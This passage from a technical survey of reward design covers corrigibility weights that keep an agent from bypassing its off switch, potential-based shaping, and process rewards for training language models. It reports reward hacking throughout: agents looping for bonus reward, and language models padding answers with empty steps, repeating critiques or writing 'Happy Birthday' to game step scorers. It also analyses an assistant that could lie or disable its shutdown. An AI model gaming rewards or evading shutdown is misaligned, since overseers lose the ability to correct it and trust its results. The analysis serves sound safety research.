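Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reached a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. They found that a single reward based only on the current step can't express most tasks with several objectives.

In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight reproduces the ranking. The weight must exceed the most a policy could gain on the task divided by the smallest non-zero loss of safety, as with the Minmax penalty. This smallest loss exists because there are finitely many deterministic policies. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But the designer needs to know the smallest loss, and a weight that works in one building may be too small in another where accidents are rarer.

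Researchers in linear optimisation have the same difficulty. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ranking if the weights are far enough apart, but that the weights used in earlier results depend on the particular problem.

The weights can also become very large, even when the designer only wants them to justify one reasonable compromise. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) gives an example in which n people each receive one item. Everyone starts with an item worth 1 to them. If two neighbours swap, one gains n − 1 and the other loses 1. For the original allocation to have the highest weighted total value, each person's weight must be at least n − 1 times that of the next, so the largest weight is at least (n − 1)^(n−1) times the smallest. With ten people, that is about 387 million.

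*A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) shows that a single objective can always express a ranking of priorities if its weights can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Standard learning software uses ordinary numbers, so it can't represent these weights.

Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, with discounting, a lexicographic objective always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. This is an advantage over a limit on harm, under which an agent may have to choose at random and its best policy can depend on where it starts.

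### Weight gaps for an agent that accepts shutdown

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, used finite weights to rank safety above usefulness. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In Nayebi's model, an AI assistant can act at once and bypass its off switch, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Neither the assistant nor the person sees the full situation. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

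| Term | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | α₁ |
| Keeping the off switch usable | −1 to 0 | α₂ |
| Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | α₃ |
| Avoiding side effects | −1 to 0 | α₄ |
| Doing the task | −B to B | α₅ |

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further inequalities:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₄ > 2B·α₅/c

where c is the size of the mildest side-effect penalty above zero. Each inequality compares what the assistant gains on one term with the most it could lose on the others. Waiting instead of acting raises the waiting term from −1 to 1, a gain of 2α₁. At worst, the assistant also goes from truth to lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and swings from the best task result to the worst, which costs 2α₃ + α₄ + 2B·α₅. Halving both sides gives the condition on α₁.

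With B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. They can be this close together because the terms are bounded and the assistant makes only one decision. If c were 0.001, α₄ would have to exceed 2,000. To avoid such large weights, Nayebi suggests rounding every side-effect penalty up to a multiple of some minimum size, which treats very small side effects as larger than they are.

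Nayebi proved that under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch usable, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. Much of this follows from the design of the terms, since the term with the largest weight directly rewards waiting. The proof also assumes that the assistant can always send a truthful message that causes no side effects by the chosen measure.

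The guarantee further assumes that rewards stay within their ranges. Nayebi also proved that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can replace its future rewards with larger ones. The weighted sum is a single reward, and its guarantee is consistent with this result only because it excludes tampering that raises rewards above their ranges.

### How learning errors enter

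In practice, a designer would have to train models to estimate the five terms, and the assistant would not plan perfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure in one decision by

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Each Δ is a safety margin based on the slack the weights leave in the corresponding inequality. It is twice the slack for α₁ and α₃, and c times the slack for α₄. Larger margins reduce the bound, but they require larger weights, which magnify errors in the terms. With c = 0.1, perfect planning and an error of up to e in each term, the best choice of weights gives a bound of about 240e. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1 percent would therefore require every safety term to be accurate to within about 0.00004.

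The paper's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorems require a limit on the error in every situation. A low average error isn't enough, because an agent that maximises the learned terms will favour situations where those terms are wrongly high.

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the assistant makes several decisions in a row. A violation now could improve all later rewards, so the proof requires each margin to exceed

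2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅)

Nayebi calculates that a designer can satisfy this for γ below 1/3 if c = 1, the most favourable case, but the calculation omits the required order of the weights. The designer does best by setting the four safety weights close to a ratio of 2:1:1:1 and making the task weight negligible. The condition then becomes 1 > 10γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/11, an effective horizon of 1.1 steps.

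For larger γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, but this can't work once γ reaches 1/2. If every reward lies between −M and M, a choice can change the current reward by at most 2M. The proof has to allow for a change of 2Mγ/(1 − γ) in later rewards, which is at least 2M when γ ≥ 1/2.

The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of decisions. When γ is about 1/11, the bound for five decisions is about 16,000 times the bound for the first decision alone.

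Nayebi also gives conditions under which the assistant benefits people overall. For one decision, a person must shut the assistant down whenever that is the better choice given the information available. For several decisions, the expected task result must be at least B, the highest result possible, in every safe situation. Even then, the formula allows no learning or planning error.

All of these guarantees apply to an assistant whose terms and weights are intact. Nayebi proved that no procedure can determine for every possibly altered agent whether it will ever violate the safety conditions, but checking a limited number of steps is still feasible. Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version of the paper, but in the 2026 workshop version calls it a formal solution, not a ready-made one for current language models. In the workshop version, Nayebi proposes finding out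 next how well models can learn the five terms.

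## Which added rewards need no bound?

A designer who adds a reward usually has to check its size against the task reward. One family of added rewards needs no such check because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged at any size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified this family in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and used it to explain why some bonuses that looked helpful had gone wrong.

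Designers add bonuses, a practice called reward shaping, because many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that explores at random may never get there. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

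*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells a similar case from Ng and colleagues' paper. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly.

Klassen (2016), in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a short row of positions. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. Each round trip then earns 1, and an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than any goal could give. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, the same round trip earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

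### Progress that the agent has to pay back

The general rule starts with a potential Φ, a score that the designer assigns to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the mail robot works on a floor with three junctions, A, B and C, in a one-way ring. The office is one step from C, and delivering the letter there gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the designer sets Φ to 0 at A, 10 at B, 20 at C and 0 at the office. The table compares the resulting rewards with a plain bonus for progress.

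| Step | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to C | 8 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 |
| C to the office | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 |

With the progress bonus, each lap from A is worth 9 + 0.9 × 8, or 16.2, and circling forever is worth 59.8. Going straight to the office is worth 16.2 + 0.81 × 50, or 56.7, so the robot earns more by circling. With the potential-based reward, a lap is worth 9 + 7.2 − 16.2 = 0. Circling forever is then worth 0 and going straight to the office is worth 40.5, both the same as without any added reward. Multiplying every potential by 1,000 would change neither value.

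The proof writes out the added rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps, all that remains is

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore loses Φ(s₀), and subtracting the same number from every return doesn't change which policy has the highest. The same holds from any later state, so shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in state s by Φ(s). As Klassen points out, policies that were nearly optimal also stay nearly optimal.

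The terms cancel on every path, however likely each path is, so the designer doesn't need to know the distance to the goal, the size of the task reward or how often the wheels slip.

Circling forever from B and delivering from B both change the return by −10, so the shaping reward gives the robot no reason to choose one over the other. People sometimes explain the result by saying that a loop earns no shaping reward, which Bahrpeyma (2026) notes is too strong in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. One lap from B, for example, is worth −2.71.

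### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, and does not have the potential-based form, changes the optimal policy in some environment. (Multiplying the task reward by a positive number is also harmless.)

The ring shows how such an environment arises. The progress bonus adds 59.8 to the value of circling but only 16.2 to the value of delivering, a difference of 43.6, whereas a potential-based reward adds the same amount to both. The bonus is harmful whenever the task reward makes delivering better than circling by less than 43.6. This is the case for a letter worth 50, because its discounted value from A is 40.5.

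The converse allows the bonus to be harmless in some environments. If the reward for the letter were 60, delivering it would be worth 64.8 with the bonus and circling would be worth 59.8, so the robot would deliver. With the reward at 50, the designer could get the same result by cutting the bonus by 8 percent. In a known environment, an added reward is harmless whenever the actions that were best for the task still have the highest Q-values, and the loop inequality is one way to check this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, a larger set than the potential-based changes.

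A designer who knows the building can therefore use a simple bonus and calculate its limit. The potential-based form is worth the extra trouble when the designer doesn't know the building, or expects the robot to move to another one.

### Endings need a potential of zero

In an episode that ends after T steps, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) may not have shrunk to near zero, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to stop. Suppose the robot can also end its episode in a storage room next to C. The room gives no task reward, but the designer assigns it a potential of 100. From C, entering the storage room gives a reward of 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70, while delivering the letter gives 50 − 20 = 30, so the robot gets more reward by abandoning the letter.

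If the episode had continued, staying in the storage room would have brought a penalty of 10 per step, and the discounted total of these penalties would have exactly offset the 90 credited on arrival. Ending the episode avoids them. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at every ending, including those caused by a time limit. Entering the storage room then earns −20 and delivering still earns 30. Bahrpeyma warns that a program that learns its own potential won't necessarily learn this zero, so the designer has to impose it.

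The same rule fixes the added constant that gave the corridor robot a higher return for never delivering its letter. A constant c is a potential-based reward whose potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In an episodic task, the potential at the ending has to be zero, so the final step must add c/(1 − γ) rather than c. With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, adding 200 instead of 2 to the last step would have made the return 291 for delivering and 200 for never delivering.

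### Φ still affects learning

The theorem compares optimal policies, but a poor choice of Φ can delay an agent in finding one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values equal Φ, provided that each Q-value is stored separately. The two agents also behave identically if each chooses the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. Φ is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, and training has to correct it where it is wrong.

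Wiewiora's result explains why learning was slow with the tier bonus in Zhou and colleagues' flag experiment. When value estimates start at zero, adding a bonus with very negative potentials has the same effect as starting with very low estimates, which discourages exploration.

The best guess is the true value of each state under an optimal policy. In the ring, those values are 40.5 at A, 45 at B and 50 at C. With these as potentials, every step on the way to the office, including the delivery, has a total reward of 0, while turning back from C to A has a total reward of −13.55. An agent that looked only at its next reward would therefore deliver the letter.

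Nobody knows these values before solving the task, so designers estimate them. Ng and colleagues tested such an estimate on a four-flag grid like the one in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, with a penalty of 1 per step. Their potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining. If the whole route takes about 40 steps, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. Agents given rewards based on this kind of potential learned the route faster.

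*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains such gains by the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward from which the agent can judge whether the action was good. When this number is small, the agent needs to explore only a critical part of the environment, and learning time depends on the size of that part.

The size of Φ matters too once a neural network estimates the values. At C, delivering is worth 13.55 more than going round again and then delivering. If the designer multiplied the potentials by 1,000, the two Q-values would be −19,950 and about −19,964. The gap would be the same, but an estimation error of 0.1 percent could hide it. Adding a constant to Φ makes no difference in theory, but Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments in which Müller and Kudenko found that it made shaping measurably more effective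 for neural-network agents.

### A faulty task reward stays faulty

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, even if that behaviour is unwanted. A potential that rises towards the office might help the corridor robot find it, but at γ = 0.99 polishing forever would still be worth 8.6 more than delivering the letter. Similarly, a potential for progress around the CoastRunners course could not have made finishing the race worth more than circling in the lagoon.

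For the same reason, a designer can't use a potential to give an agent a second goal. If Φ measured how clean the floor was, the robot would earn reward for cleaning and lose it again by the end of the episode. An optimal robot would clean only when doing so didn't reduce its reward for deliveries. A designer who wants the robot to give up some delivery time for a cleaner floor has to add a reward that changes the optimal policy, and that reward needs a bound.

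The guarantee also requires keeping the task reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping from methods that train an agent on a learned reward, such as a model of human preferences, rather than a task reward. The theorem doesn't apply to those methods because they have no original reward whose optimal policies could be preserved.

### Bonuses for novelty

A common way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent for reaching states that are unfamiliar or hard to predict. These bonuses can also outweigh the reward for the intended task. In one experiment that Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated maze got stuck watching a screen of random images, which it could never learn to predict.

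Such bonuses depend on the agent's history as well as its current state, so no fixed Φ can represent them. Later work showed that the potential may change during training, provided that the reward for arriving in a state and the penalty for leaving it use the same potential value. Learning from stored experience can violate this condition. If training rewards the robot for arriving at B using a potential of 10 and later penalizes it for leaving B using a revised potential of 4, every visit yields a net gain of 5.4, and the robot can again gain reward by going in loops.

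A potential can also measure what the agent has learned so far. Suppose Φ is the number of different rooms the robot has entered across all its episodes. Once the robot has entered every room, Φ stops rising and no action can earn more from it. Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 proof by Lidayan and colleagues that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the policy that is optimal with the bonus eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best task return.

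Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found a way to convert almost any novelty bonus into one that needs no bound. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method subtracts all the earlier bonuses, scaled up to offset discounting, so the added reward totals zero for every policy. The method excludes the few types of bonus that depend on actions the agent takes later. In two small test environments, the conversion kept agents from settling on bad policies and sometimes sped up learning.

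The bonus can guide the agent only until the agent learns about the deduction that later offsets it. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues therefore consider the long delay an advantage, but the deduction grows exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, encountered this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. Agents whose bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode never scored a point. Agents whose bonuses were each subtracted one step later did better, but still scored less than agents with the unmodified bonus. Fading the bonus out by the middle of training also preserves the optimal policy in theory, but the agents' scores fell as the bonus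 faded and never recovered.

ADOPS does not use the potential-based form. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future task reward and its future bonuses, and ADOPS changes a bonus only when that bonus would alter the choice between actions. In effect, it calculates a new bound at every step. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 50 for the task and earns no bonus, while another is worth 45 and earns a bonus of 8, with no difference in later bonuses. ADOPS cuts the 8 to just under 5, so the usual action still has the higher total.

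The correction therefore depends on accurate estimates of what each action is worth for the task, which a potential-based reward doesn't need. An agent that has rarely seen a task reward doesn't have these estimates. The proof also assumes that training won't settle on a worse action over a better one when the correction leaves the two tied, as it sometimes can.

All three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than the earlier methods. Only the version that phased in the correction as the estimates improved did significantly better than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence, because the team tested three versions and the result comes from a single game.

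## What changes when episodes or answers grow longer?

As with the polishing robot, a small reward at every step can outweigh a large one for finishing. When episodes have a step limit, the outcome depends on that limit. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step and 10 for finishing its task, with no discounting and a limit of 1,000 steps. If it never finishes, it collects 100. If it finishes after 100 steps, it collects only 20. With a reward of c per step, a finishing reward of R and a limit of H steps, finishing at step T is better if

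R > c·(H − T)

so the finishing reward would have to exceed 90. With a limit of 150 steps, anything above 5 would have been enough. A designer who tests an agent in short episodes and then raises the limit can therefore change the optimal policy without touching any reward. In Snake, growing longer used up the board and so limited what the drugs could earn, but here extra length brings extra reward.

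### Positive and negative rewards per step

A negative reward per step can make an agent end the episode early, like the robot on the shelf that could gain by crashing. If a robot loses 0.1 per step and needs 150 steps to earn a reward of 10 for finishing, its total is 10 − 15 = −5. If it ends the episode by rolling down the stairs after 5 steps, its total is −0.5. Ending early is the best policy whenever the penalties for the remaining steps would add up to more than the reward for finishing.

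Designers can choose the sign of a per-step reward to suit the task. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) explains that a landing task uses negative step rewards because ending the episode there usually means success. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a humanoid robot that is learning to move a constant positive reward at each step, to discourage it from ending the episode early. A sign that suits the task can also make a poor learning method look good. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with an environment in which the agent can alternate between two states or end the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one version and −1 in the other, so a method that always learns negative rewards does well in the second version but badly in the first.

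The problem is common in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one popular method, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent is rewarded for steps that look like the expert's. Some versions use −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others use log D, which is always negative. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when the positive version keeps an agent from finishing, assuming a perfect classifier and a reward of 1 for an expert step and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive 1, or step away and back forever and receive 1 on every second step. Looping has a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.618 and is about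 50 when γ is 0.99.

Jena and colleagues also fixed D at 0.5, so that the reward contained no information about the expert. With the negative version, agents still learned to reach the goal in two simple grid worlds, because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the negative rewards. In worlds where lava or a wrong door also ended the episode, agents with negative rewards learned poor policies.

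The proposed remedy is the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like steps and negative for others. If a perfect classifier gives rewards of 1 and −1, the robot no longer gains anything by stepping away and back. But the proof assumes that each step away takes one step to undo. In the ring of junctions from the previous section, the robot can take one wrong turn from C to A, then two correct steps back to C. At γ = 0.99, repeating this loop from C gives a discounted return of about 33, while delivering the letter gives 1.

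### How rewards train a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt and the tokens so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the whole answer is an episode. The model ends the episode by choosing a special end token, so it controls the length of its answers up to a limit the designer sets.

An outcome reward scores the finished answer, typically with 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, such as a line of algebra. These scores usually come from a process reward model, a second model trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

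Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training scores them against each other. Each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 3 of 12 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic method, all tokens of an answer share one advantage, so if one mistake in a ten-step solution makes the answer wrong, training makes the nine good steps less likely too.

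Adding a constant to every answer's reward changes nothing, because the mean rises by the same amount. But a constant added at every step does not cancel out, because longer answers receive more of it in total.

### Paying for every reasoning step

By 2024, process reward models were already good at picking the best of many finished answers, and researchers hoped they would also help in training. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They gave each answer a reward of 5 if it was correct, plus the sum of its step scores, each at most 1. They trained the model with PPO, which estimates the baseline with a second network instead of a group of answers.

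The model learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote five headings such as "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote a long run of empty steps, some only a word or a symbol. The empty steps that Gao and colleagues show scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole answer received a reward of 146.42. At 0.12 each, 42 empty steps add as much reward as a correct answer.

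The same thing happens with other kinds of steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that match those of human reviewers. When the reward counted how many of the reviewers' points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A score that also included precision worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward then rose while its outcome reward fell.

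Rewarding the share of correct steps instead of their number isn't safe either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) gave 60 percent of the reward for a correct verdict on the whole solution and 40 percent for the fraction of steps judged correct. If 3 of 19 steps are wrong, that fraction is 84 percent, and splitting the correct steps until there are 39 steps in total raises it to 92 percent. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but used 39 later. When another scheme divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into a single step, which earned the full reward at once.

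### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways of keeping the total bounded however many steps the model writes. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

reward for step k = min(score_k − η, 0)

Clip gives good steps a reward of zero and bad steps a negative reward, so the step rewards can't add up to more than zero. With η at 0.5, for example, an empty step that scores 0.12 receives a reward of −0.38. These negative rewards could encourage the model to stop early, but the reward of 5 for a correct answer works against that.

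Delta pays the difference between each score and the next one. The second-to-last step earns its own score, and the last step earns only the outcome reward. For an answer with K steps, the step rewards add up to

(score₁ − score₂) + (score₂ − score₃) + … + score_(K−1) = score₁

This is a telescoping sum like the one for potential-based rewards. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which total 0.9. Adding a hundred empty steps would leave the total at 0.9.

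Delta doesn't completely remove the incentive to pad. Training credits each step with all rewards from that step onwards, which under Delta add up to the step's own score plus the outcome reward. The last step gets only the outcome reward, so when the model could finish, writing an empty step that scores 0.12 instead still gets 0.12 more credit. The total reward stays the same because 0.12 is subtracted from the previous step's reward, but the empty step's credit doesn't include that earlier reward. Applying Clip first removes this incentive if the threshold is above 0.12, because the empty step's score is then negative.

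The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always chose the most likely token.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

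The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five training rounds, because accuracy fell further in later rounds. Both bounds prevented the collapse, but the process rewards added little to accuracy. Across six models of two sizes, adding them with Clip and Delta changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding only correct answers.

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a telescoping reward that doesn't need a process reward model. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each step, had it answer several times from there, and measured its accuracy. A step's reward is the change in accuracy since the previous cut, so the rewards add up to the accuracy at the end minus the accuracy at the start. This is a potential-based reward whose potential is the current chance of success.

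Most steps leave the accuracy unchanged and so receive no reward, which makes learning slow. Yue and colleagues therefore gave such steps a discounted share of the next large change, if one follows within a fixed number of steps. The sum then no longer telescopes. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a window of three steps, a rise in accuracy of 0.5 can produce a total reward of 1.72, so idle steps before the rise add reward, but only up to three of them.

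In practice, the answers became shorter. On a 2024 mathematics competition, one model's average answer length fell from 12,605 to 7,065 tokens, while its accuracy went from 28.8 to 29.2 percent. The average was 8,638 tokens without the discounted shares and 11,111 with ordinary outcome rewards.

### Counting only the worst step

People who use process reward models to choose among finished answers often rank each answer by its lowest step score, because a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. An extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so padding never raises the return.

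They implement this by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and adding up the results as usual. The weights sum to 1, so the total always lies between the lowest and highest scores. With their setting of T = 0.1, the lowest score gets almost all the weight.

One of their examples shows why summing rewards fails. The model wrote three planning steps and then a six-step solution with errors. Summing gave the planning steps advantages of 2.5, 1.6 and 0.8 and all six solution steps negative advantages, so the model would learn to plan and never solve. Taking the minimum instead gave all nine steps negative advantages, with the largest penalty on the first error.

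Cheng and colleagues compared the summation and minimum rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summation, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, the score rose to 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from outcome rewards alone. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems to the minimum rule raised the score to 53.3. With or without these outcome rewards, the minimum rule needed about 30 percent as many training steps as outcome rewards alone to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

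The speed-up is more convincing than the final average of 53.3. Nearly all of the combined method's lead comes from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods scored 60. Without AMC23, the three averages lie between 45.3 and 46.0. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

The minimum removes the reward for extra steps, but it also gives the model a reason to write too few, since every step is another chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues observed three exploits in all:

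- Under summation, the model planned without solving.
- With a baseline that penalised answers for having more steps, it wrote the whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that separate steps.
- With process rewards only, it wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

The last of these appeared at training step 270 even with the minimum rule. The process reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave a high score to a harmless phrase that no solution followed. Adding outcome rewards for some problems prevented this, because an empty answer is never correct.

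Longer answers can still receive more reward in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that process reward models tend to give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. Outcome rewards are vulnerable too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a combined run, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. Giving such answers no reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

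### Credit up to the first mistake

The minimum rule penalises the sound steps that lead up to an error. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, treat them more leniently. A second model, the teacher, finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, and the tokens before it get a different advantage from those after it. If A_cor and A_inc are the GRPO advantages of correct and wrong answers, the new advantages per token are:

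| Token | Advantage |
|---|---|
| In a correct answer | A_cor − b |
| In a wrong answer, before the first mistake | λ·A_cor − b |
| In a wrong answer, from the mistake onwards | A_inc − b |

The setting λ determines how much credit a sound beginning gets. The offset b is the average advantage over all tokens in the group, and subtracting it makes the final advantages average zero.

Rewarding the correct opening of a flawed answer creates a new reason to pad, because a model that can't solve a problem could write correct but useless text for as long as possible before making its mistake. Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule this out.

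The first is that a correct answer must have a higher total advantage than any wrong one. The most a wrong answer can collect is the advantage for a sound token multiplied by the maximum length L_max. With L_cor as the average length of correct answers, the condition is

L_max·(λ·A_cor − b) < L_cor·(A_cor − b)

If b is positive and λ is at most 1, then λ·A_cor − b is no larger than λ·(A_cor − b). Putting in this larger value and cancelling A_cor − b leaves

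λ < L_cor / L_max

In their data, correct answers averaged about 0.3 times the maximum length, so λ should stay below 0.3.

Suppose a group has two correct answers of 1,200 tokens and two wrong answers of 2,000 tokens, each with its mistake halfway through. Then A_cor is 1 and A_inc is −1. The last column of the table shows what a wrong answer would receive if its mistake came at the 4,096-token limit and b stayed the same.

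| λ | b | Advantage of a sound token in a wrong answer | Total for a correct answer | Highest total for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 1,125 | −256 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1,031 | 448 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 938 | 1,152 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 750 | 2,560 |

The limit from the formula is 1,200/4,096, or 0.29. In this group wrong answers overtake correct ones only when λ exceeds 0.43, so the condition is sufficient and a larger λ may be harmless. But the limit protects only correct answers of average length. At λ = 0.25, a correct answer of 400 tokens has a total of 344, less than the 448 that a padded wrong answer could receive. To protect every correct answer, the designer would have to use the length of the shortest one in the formula.

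The second condition is that padding a wrong answer must never pay. One more sound token before the mistake adds λ·A_cor − b to the answer's total, so the condition is

λ ≤ b / A_cor

Han and colleagues measured b at about 0.05. When half of a group's answers are correct, A_cor is 1 and λ can be at most 0.05, and the limit falls to 0.03 when a quarter are correct. They therefore set λ to 0 in their main experiments, which spares sound beginnings most of the penalty but gives them no positive credit.

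Even λ = 0 fails the second condition if b is negative. At λ = 0, b is negative when correct answers are shorter on average than the part of the wrong answers after the mistake. If the wrong answers in the example had 3,000 tokens instead of 2,000, b would be −0.07, and each sound token before the mistake would receive 0.07. Han and colleagues exclude such groups from the analysis because training on them shortens answers overall.

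They measure this overall effect by treating every token except the last as a decision to continue and the last as a decision to stop. The pressure towards longer answers is the total advantage of the decisions to continue minus that of the decisions to stop. For ordinary GRPO, this pressure is proportional to the average length of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, so answers grow only if the correct ones are already longer. For Cliff, it is proportional to b, which rises with λ. If half the answers are correct and mistakes come halfway through, answers grow at λ = 0 when correct ones are more than half as long as wrong ones, and at λ = 0.5 when they are more than a quarter as long. At λ = 1, answers always grow.

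Han and colleagues tried three values of λ on a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

At λ = 1 the answers were 30 percent longer than at λ = 0 and slightly less accurate, as the analysis predicts. But the answers did not get longer at λ = 0.5, which is also above the limits from both conditions, perhaps because the first condition is stricter than necessary. Han and colleagues also made padding harder in ways the formulas leave out. They told the teacher to treat repetitive text as a mistake, and they counted any answer that reached the length limit as wrong from its first token.

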